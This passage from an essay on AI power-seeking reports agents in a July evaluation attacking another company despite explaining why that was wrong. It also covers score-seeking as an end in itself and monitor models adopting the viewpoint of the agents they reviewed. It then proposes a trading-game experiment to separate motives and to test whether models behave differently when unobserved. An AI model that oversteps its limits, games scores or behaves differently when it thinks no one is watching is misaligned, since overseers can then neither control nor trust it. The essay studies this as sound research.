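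The agents in July could explain why attacking another company was wrong, yet most of them did it. This counts against Thorstad's reason for doubting that the case of the keys and chests tells us much about language models, which is that they can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. His distinction between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity is better supported. The agents showed hardly any interest in people. In all the records, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

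If the agents had anything like a drive, it was probably for a high score. Patel wondered why they cared about the result, since this was a test and would not affect their training. Cotra answered that a model that tried hard only in training would be useless, so its developers would train it again until it kept trying elsewhere. An agent that wants a high score even when the score brings it nothing has turned a means into an end, as the key-collecting agent did. Power is then useful to it as a means to that score, and a more capable agent with the same desire could have a reason to take control of whatever decides its score.

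All this relies heavily on what the agents wrote while reasoning, and stated reasons are not always the real ones. METR also had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed that these copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

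### An experiment that could separate the motives

Passwords, administrator rights and extra computers are useful, but they are also familiar to models, which have read about them and probably benefited from them in training. When a model seeks them, we therefore can't tell whether the reason is their usefulness or their familiarity. An experiment would have to vary the two separately.

Suppose a model plays a trading game in which it scores a point for each delivery. It can give up one delivery in exchange for the right to decide what the other players do. In the familiar version, this right is called "administrator rights". In the unfamiliar version, it is called a "tessel", and the model must learn what that means from the rules. In some games, directing the other players leads to many more deliveries. In others it makes no difference, and nothing carries over when the game ends, so the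 model has no reason to keep a reserve.

| Motive | Familiar and useful | Familiar but useless | Unfamiliar and useful | Unfamiliar and useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from the task | Buys | Doesn't buy | Buys | Doesn't buy |
| Imitation, or a liking for familiar kinds of power | Buys | Buys | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |
| General liking for power | Buys | Buys | Buys | Buys |

The table treats each motive as if it worked alone. A model that can reason will acquire useful power whatever its other preferences, so testing whether it seeks power for its own sake requires games in which power is useless.

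Models may also buy things for no good reason, so some games should offer a useless object that gives no control over anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model buys this object in 5 per cent of games, useless administrator rights in 25 per cent and useless tessels in 6 per cent. Familiarity with administrator rights would then explain almost all of the model's preference for them. If it also bought useless tessels in 25 per cent of games, it would seem to like control over others in general, including a kind it had never encountered. The researchers could then raise the price to see how many deliveries the model would give up, much as economists measured what people would pay for the right to make a decision.

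Researchers would also have to check that the model understood the game, because a model that had misread the rules would look like one that sought power for its own sake. They could ask it to predict its score with and without the tessel before each purchase, and count only the games in which it predicted no benefit.

Imitation and a learned liking produce the same row in the table, so separating them requires changing both the model's role and its training. If the model buys fewer rights when its role in the game is a junior clerk than when it is a general, it is probably imitating. To vary the training, researchers could use one of the open models that, as Mitchell told Quanta Magazine, nonprofit groups now release with full information about their data. They could train one copy on a hundred varied tasks in which controlling others usually leads to reward, and another on similar tasks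 in which it never does. A preference that existed before this training and appears in both copies must have come from the text, while one that appears only in the first copy must have come from reward.

If that preference extended to tessels, it would be the closest thing yet to an artificial version of the drive that evolution may have given us. The researchers could test its strength by telling the model to hand its tessels back and seeing whether it did so when it thought nobody would check. The game should look like ordinary work, since a model may leave the tessels alone if it recognises a test.
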